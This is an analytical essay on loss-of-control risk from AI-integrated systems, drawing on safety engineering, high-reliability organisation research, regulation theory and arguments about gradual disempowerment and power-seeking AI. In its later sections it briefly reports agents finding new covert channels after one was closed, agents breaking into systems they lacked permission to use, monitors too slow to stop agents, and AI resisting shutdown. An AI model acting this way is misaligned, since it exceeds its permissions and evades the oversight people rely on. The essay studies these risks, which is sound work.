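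The best test Leveson cites is a comparison of HAZOP and STPA at a fertiliser plant. The team using HAZOP, the process industry's usual method, recommended 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a hydrogen fire. Neither team knew about the fire. Leveson counts the comparison in favour of STPA, but it covers only one plant, and she is STPA's leading advocate.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causes of harm from AI that a less structured analysis may miss. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents work on its own software. Although they assumed that the company already had monitoring, human review and restricted access, they found that delay can make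 a valid control action useless. If an agent makes one change a minute and the monitor reports after half an hour, the agent will have made 30 more changes by the time the reviewer presses "stop". They also found that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually weaken safeguards.

Carlucci and colleagues based their imaginary company on public documents, which named someone with authority to expand the use of a model but nobody with authority to reduce it. Real companies may have someone with authority to reduce it even if their public documents don't mention it. The result is a list of questions to ask companies, not evidence that any company is unsafe.

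### Are accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems can't be made safe. Their parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee or even see as they occur, and tight coupling leaves no time to work out what is happening. Perrow called accidents in such systems normal because people should expect them, even if they are rare.

Perrow's main case was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's conclusion: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." He also thought that staff need freedom to improvise when the system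 surprises them but strict central command when there is no time to confer, and he doubted that one organisation could provide both.

Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to manage it. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described flight operations on aircraft carriers, which they considered the most extreme case they had studied. They observed that nobody on or off the ship could know every task needed to keep the aircraft flying safely. The crew divided the work among small groups that communicated constantly, and any sailor who saw a danger could stop flight operations without asking a superior. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, describes different lines of authority for normal, busy and emergency periods, a direct answer to Perrow's dilemma.

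The group also studied air traffic control. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep wide gaps between aircraft, so they have time to correct a mistake. Air traffic control is therefore less tightly coupled than it looks, and its safety record is also evidence for modular design and spare capacity.

But good safety records can mislead. A ship with a 10% chance of disaster each year still has a 12% chance of getting through 20 years without one, so researchers who look for clean records will find some ships that were lucky rather than careful. Reliability can also disappear quickly. In 2001 the US submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese ship and killed nine people. The sonar operator and another crew member had not questioned their captain, though their jobs required it, and the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter, APSF (2003), judged that the crew had gone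 from high to low reliability within hours. If an organisation counts as highly reliable only until it has an accident, the label doesn't help prevent accidents.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accuse researchers of confusing reliability with safety. In *Safety-III*, Leveson points out that a gun that always fires is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping centre, but not equally safe. She adds that organisations that followed high-reliability principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. That claim is hard to accept given her other 2026 paper, which describes Texas City managers who didn't welcome reports of safety problems and tolerated broken alarms, nearly the opposite of what the carrier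 crews did.

Both sides may be right. Rochlin and colleagues themselves wrote that the idea of normal accidents seemed well founded in theory and experience. Perrow argues that accidents in such systems will never stop altogether, and the carrier research suggests that they can become much rarer. Commercial aviation, a complex system that depends heavily on computers, supports the second claim because its accident rate has fallen enormously. But the industry learned from decades of crashes, each of which left the rest of it intact.

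### Acting early on little information

Kolt and colleagues propose three principles for regulating AI. First, regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, using automated oversight if necessary, since human reviewers can't follow millions of uses of the same tool. Second, regulation should adapt as new information arrives. Third, regulators should act on less evidence if a risk could spread quickly through connected systems. For example, they might tighten a safety standard when interim tests reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results.

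Kolt and colleagues argue that the cost of delay in such systems often multiplies, while early measures tend to have costs that merely add up. Suppose a new guardrail costs 10, and a suspected fault, if real, has done harm of 1 so far. The regulator can require the guardrail now or wait six months for a full study. If the harm doubles every month, it will reach 64. With a probability $p$ that the fault is real, acting now costs $10 + p$ on average, while waiting costs $p(64 + 10)$, because the regulator still has to pay for the guardrail at the end. Acting now is cheaper if

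$$10 + p < 74p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.14.$$

If the harm instead grows by 1 each month, it reaches only 7, and the regulator should act now only if $p$ is above 0.63. The case for early action therefore depends heavily on how the harm grows, which is also hard to know early. After one month the harm is 2 in both cases, and after two it is 4 or 3, a difference that a rough estimate could easily miss. Kolt and colleagues suggest examining how closely an AI system is connected to others, which a regulator can do before any harm occurs. This is sensible, but they leave the thresholds to future research.

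Early measures can also have larger downsides than expected. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a working paper, Paz (2025) argues that companies redesign their products around legal categories, so compliance rises while the harm moves somewhere with less monitoring. He also warns that some paths are hard to reverse once an industry has settled into them. Paz does not measure these effects, so their size is unknown. If he is right, a regulator that adapts its approach based on compliance reports is relying on a poor measure of harm.

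Kolt and colleagues' proposals therefore look strongest where the measures are cheap, easy to withdraw and informative. A duty to report incidents is a good example, because it gives the regulator evidence it lacks. A ban on a whole class of models is much harder to justify on a 14% suspicion, because its cost may also multiply if other useful products depend on those models.

### Where these methods fail

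These methods all replace a long forecast, usually with a recent measurement and an effective response. Both can be hard to obtain in systems that include AI.

The system may move too fast. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) extended the method of Ott and colleagues to systems as fast as the controller by calculating each push one or more cycles ahead. In the lake, each extra year of lead time doubles the effect of a measurement error, so calculating ahead soon stops working. An operator who can't speed up the monitoring can sometimes slow down the system, as air traffic controllers do by spacing out aircraft. An AI company could make its agents wait for approval before important actions, but they would lose some of the speed that makes them useful.

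Some mistakes can't be undone. After a large shock, the operator of the lake can wait for the population to come back within range only if some fish survive. If the operator raises $r$ to 4.1 when the population is at 0.5, the population overshoots the lake's capacity, and in the model the fish then die out. Similarly, a company can't recall an AI model whose parameters it has published, though it can withdraw one that runs on its own computers.

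The system itself may change. If the normal breeding rate in the lake drifts by just over 1%, pushes based on the old measurements no longer keep the population in range. A developer who replaces a model every few months faces a similar problem, since the old model's safeguards may not suit the new one's abilities. Carlucci and colleagues require safeguards to match the deployed model's abilities at all times. This is hard when the developer can't predict those abilities and may discover them only after release.

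Finally, companies and trained models, unlike fish, may learn the operator's rule. If training rewards a model for results and penalises only the misbehaviour that a monitor detects, it can reinforce misbehaviour that the monitor misses. When OpenAI closed the route its agents had used to leave notes, they found another within about a day. Physical barriers are less vulnerable to this than monitors, because the wrong connector won't fit however hard someone tries. But a barrier has to cover every route, including those built for another purpose. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, but they reached one another through a store meant to supply them with software.

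## From weak control to catastrophe

Most failures of control cost time or money and do no lasting damage. The claim that weak control over AI-integrated systems also makes catastrophe more likely rests on an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Essential services and institutions come to depend on AI-integrated systems.
2. People's influence over these systems is weak, or its effects are unpredictable.
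3. Some of the courses these systems may take are catastrophic.
4. Nobody corrects the course in time.
5. Catastrophe therefore becomes more likely.

None of this requires an AI that wants to hurt anyone. But each premise needs its own evidence, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist. Showing that a failure can spread, for example, doesn't show that humanity could never recover from it. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction.

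### Coming to depend on AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to create the dependence. A company that has people check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Even the expectation of automation may be enough to create it. If students think AI will soon do all translation, fewer will learn languages, and before long there will be too few translators to do without the AI. Switching it off then does more harm, as it did at the hospital that had cut its night rounds.

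Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect all this to happen slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to spread because organisations had to change how they worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, partly because of regulation and partly because people won't trust a system with major tasks until it has worked well on minor ones. If they are right, people will have time to notice most problems while they are still small.

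One example is a sepsis model from Epic, an American company that makes software for hospitals. The model treated antibiotics a doctor had already prescribed as a sign of sepsis, and it missed two thirds of cases in an outside test published in 2021. This is a good reason for hospitals to be cautious, but hundreds were already using the model when the test came out. People may not use the time that slow adoption gives them to check a system.

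### How weak is human influence?

The evidence for the second premise is uneven. Developers can change a single model a great deal, and automated searches have reduced many known faults. But side effects are harder to foresee, as is the joint behaviour of many models and the people who react to them.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) makes the much stronger claim that people can't fully control advanced AI. He complains that researchers are trying to solve the control problem although nobody has shown that it has a solution. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe. But he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks a solution to the hardest case would also cover the easier ones.

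This reasoning works in only one direction. Even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, people may still be able to control the model that schedules a country's power stations. Undecidability results don't show otherwise, because they rule out only a checker that is right about every program. Yampolskiy himself quotes a warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a claim of impossibility covers every method anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute it.

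Yampolskiy also holds that where humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". But partial safety is worth a great deal, especially if it keeps improving. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of getting through a century. If partial safety cuts the risk to 0.1% a year, the chance is 90%. He could rightly reply that any fixed risk eventually leads to catastrophe, but the risk may keep falling. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance that the catastrophe never happens is about 82%.

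### Which courses are catastrophic?

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth or more of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential outcomes into human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose all real influence over the future.

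Widespread use of the same model is one way ordinary failures could become catastrophic. Suppose 100 regions each run their power grid with a different model, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, one region loses power each year, and its neighbours can send help. If all 100 regions instead use the same model, with a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once, the average is still one regional failure a year. But the failures now come together, as a total blackout about once a century, with no neighbours able to help. Comparing only average losses would miss this difference.

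Even a very long disruption, such as a blackout, doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many different places, that some depend on infrastructure much less than others, and that survivors may be able to rebuild. They think the mechanisms of failure can be studied now, but consider the steps from failure to an existential outcome the most uncertain part. The third premise is therefore much better supported for large disasters than for extinction.

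Academic papers on existential risk have done little to fill this gap. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, each read by at least two of the three reviewers. The review found many bold claims with little support, including models of accelerating growth and speculative calculations of tipping points. Several papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness. In one, the long term begins when AI becomes conscious of itself. Few papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

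The argument from weak control doesn't depend on machine consciousness, so it escapes some of this criticism. However, it depends heavily on claims about infrastructure and institutions, the subjects that these papers neglect. (The review covers only articles that two academic databases listed by September 2024. It therefore leaves out books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place, as well as the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.)

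### Correction that comes too late

Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between important changes to a system with the time people need to assess and respond to one. If a company releases a new version every three months and the regulator needs a year to assess one, each assessment will be four versions out of date when it appears. This doesn't prove that anything will go wrong, because existing limits may cover the new versions too, or the company may have to wait for approval.

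They also draw on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. By their account, the report describes agents that carry out longer series of actions with less oversight but are still unreliable at complex tasks, and a gap between how systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in use. According to Chin and colleagues, the report uses "loss of control" to mean AI systems operating outside human control. That is narrower than the fourth premise, under which a disaster may develop even if every AI system follows its instructions.

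The main reason for optimism is that institutions adapt. Aviation, medicine, nuclear energy and finance all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards, and Sienicki and Sienicki consider this a substantial reason to be cautious about predicting catastrophe. But adaptation can lag behind fast-changing technology. Industries have also learned much from accidents, and Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential one. The record is therefore most reassuring about dangers that first appear as small failures.

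### When the conclusion follows

Even if all four premises are true, catastrophe becomes more likely only by comparison with something else, usually the system that people would have used instead. Let $f$ be the number of times a year that a system starts on a dangerous course, and $c$ the share of those courses that people correct in time. The expected number of catastrophes a year is then

$$f(1-c).$$

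The table compares a system run by people with two that include AI. The figures are invented.

| System | Starts on a dangerous course | Share that people correct | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by people | Once in 50 years | 90% | Once in 500 years |
| With AI, weak correction | Once in 200 years | 50% | Once in 400 years |
| With AI, better correction | Once in 200 years | 70% | Once in 667 years |

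Both systems with AI go wrong only a quarter as often as the one run by people. The first still causes more catastrophes than the system run by people, because people correct so few of its mistakes. They would have to correct 60% of them for the two systems to cause equally many catastrophes. Weak control therefore makes catastrophe more likely only if the loss of correction outweighs any gain in reliability. People would need a long time to learn this from experience, since the more dangerous AI system would probably run for decades without any trouble.

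### Markets, states and gradual disempowerment

Nobody controls the world economy, and governments seldom turn out as their founders intended. People have lived with both for centuries, and have mostly grown richer and healthier. Lee (2021), whom Chin and colleagues cite, argues that people can't lose control because they never had it. A reader could reasonably ask why a society full of AI should be any worse.

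Kulveit and colleagues reply that markets and states have served people fairly well because they needed people. People influence these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also without trying. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, so businesses have to make things that ordinary people want and can afford. A government that ruins its citizens loses its tax revenue, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse an order.

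Governments depend on people for taxes and loyal policing, and this dependence provides damping feedbacks that nobody designed. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies, and if AI also did the policing, it wouldn't need loyal police officers. These checks on government would then weaken without anyone deciding to abolish them. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*. In the milder version, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the extreme version, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

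Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one part of society might not rescue another. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend their earnings on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and so weaken the laws and attitudes that might have restrained them.

The best existing example that Kulveit and colleagues give is the *rentier state*, a country whose government lives on oil or similar income and can ignore its taxpayers. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of one check. The stable share of income going to labour also shows that a century of automation has not had the effect that Kulveit and colleagues fear. They expect AI to be different because it could replace people in nearly all mental work rather than in a few narrow tasks. Most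 of their argument depends on this. If AI can replace people so widely, the history of uncontrolled markets and states is weak evidence about what comes next, because those markets and states always needed people.

### Accumulating risk and resistance to it

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route. It contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which many lesser harms add up. In its main scenario, as summarised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations slowly wear down society's resilience, until a chain of events causes an irreversible collapse.

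Whether harms accumulate like this depends on how fast society repairs them. Suppose AI adds 1 unit of damage a year and society repairs a share $\rho$ of the existing damage. If $D_t$ is the damage in year $t$, then

$$D_{t+1} = (1-\rho)D_t + 1,$$

and the damage settles at $1/\rho$. A society that repairs 20% a year never has more than 5 units of damage. One that repairs 5% is heading for 20, and if institutions collapse at 10 units, they do so in year 14. Both societies suffer the same new harm each year. Kasirzadeh's scenario is therefore most plausible where the harms also slow down the repairs, for example because people no longer trust the newspapers that report the problems.

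Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedback that makes things worse, and treat people as onlookers. He expects people to resist, as did the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, the rioters who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America, which demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. He adds that a single worldwide decline is unlikely because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

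Jedlička's objection is a good one, but he overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether states, markets and culture could keep one another in check, and they argue that AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow. Jedlička also concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance is a damping feedback of unknown strength, so it makes both scenarios less certain without showing that they are unlikely. Resistance may also be dangerous. Jedlička thinks some of the worst disruption could come from conflict over AI that people expect but that doesn't exist yet.

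### The argument about AI that seeks power

The better-known argument for AI catastrophe has different premises. Bales outlines it in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, then examines what would follow if it were right. It starts from the premise that some future AI systems will choose their actions to promote a goal. Money, technology and other kinds of power help with almost any goal, so many of these systems will seek them. They may succeed, because they will be capable and numerous, and people will already have put them in important positions. Nobody yet knows how to ensure their goals include respect for people. Bales doesn't find the argument decisive, and guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

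This argument doesn't require the AI to be hostile either. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an AI might resist being switched off because it can't finish its task once it is off. They add that mathematical results on power-seeking describe ideal decision-makers in particular kinds of environment and don't show that a given trained model will seek power.

The two arguments call for different remedies. If developers could give every AI system exactly the goals they intended, there would be much less reason to fear that one would seize power. But well-behaved systems could still fail together, or gradually replace the people whose work had kept governments responsive. Grey and Segerie call such dangers systemic and note that they don't require any single AI system to behave badly. A country that kept a workable alternative for every essential service would have little to fear from dependence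 on AI, but an AI that sought power might still threaten it.

Real incidents can involve both problems. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents broke into systems they had no permission to use, and OpenAI got information too late to stop them.

### Safety measures are interventions too

If interventions in complex systems are often weak or unpredictable, the same must be true of measures to make AI safer. Kulveit and colleagues give several examples of how such measures might backfire. If AI takes people's jobs, the government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes. If the government regulates AI-made news and entertainment to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains more power over what they see. Giving voters more power over the state would counter this, but it would also let AI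 affect the state more by influencing voters' opinions.

These examples support combining measures and watching the results, not doing nothing. If interventions were too weak for any safety rule to reduce the danger, abolishing every rule couldn't increase it, which hardly anyone believes.

Unpredictable effects matter less if people can reverse a measure. Suppose a new rule is equally likely to reduce harm by 2 units a year or to increase it by 2. If it stays in force for ten years whatever happens, its expected effect is zero. If the regulator can tell after one year whether it works and withdraw a bad rule, the rule either prevents 20 units of harm or adds 2, for an average reduction of 9. This advantage disappears if the effect takes ten years to show, which may well be true of AI's effects on democracy.

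A measure can also look harmful when it has worked. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that preventing some catastrophes changes the mix of those that remain. Suppose there are ten equally likely catastrophes, and civilisation would recover from nine of them. A measure that prevents eight of those nine leaves one recoverable catastrophe and one permanent one. The permanent share rises from 10% to 50%, even though there are far fewer catastrophes and the permanent one is no more likely than before.

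### An AI system faces the same limits

An AI system that tried to control the world would face the same complexity that people do. Better measurements of the chaotic lake would extend the AI's forecasts no further than a person's. The AI would get some information late and some not at all. People would react to what it did, and many would try to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that being good at reasoning doesn't by itself give a system resources, authority or anyone's cooperation.

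These limits make it less plausible that an AI could make a long, detailed plan and carry it out without problems. They are less of an obstacle to an AI that adjusts its actions as it goes, because it can use feedback instead of a long forecast. Such an AI could also monitor more indicators than a human government and respond faster. The limits would still apply, but the AI might get closer to them than people can.

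How much control an AI would need depends on what it was trying to do. Bales distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment: *domination*, in which AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people; *incapacitation*, in which they undermine people's ability to build good lives; and *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Bales concludes that the most radical forms would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

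Damaging a system usually takes much less control than governing it. Suppose a food network has 64 possible states and feeds everyone in only 4 of them. To govern the network, an AI would have to steer it to a particular state and hold it there. But a shock that put the network in a random state would leave people hungry 60 times out of 64. Real food networks absorb most shocks, so a single one would usually do less harm than this. A faulty update to a model that every supplier used could cause such a shock without any AI planning it, and the difficulty of controlling a complex system would not prevent it.
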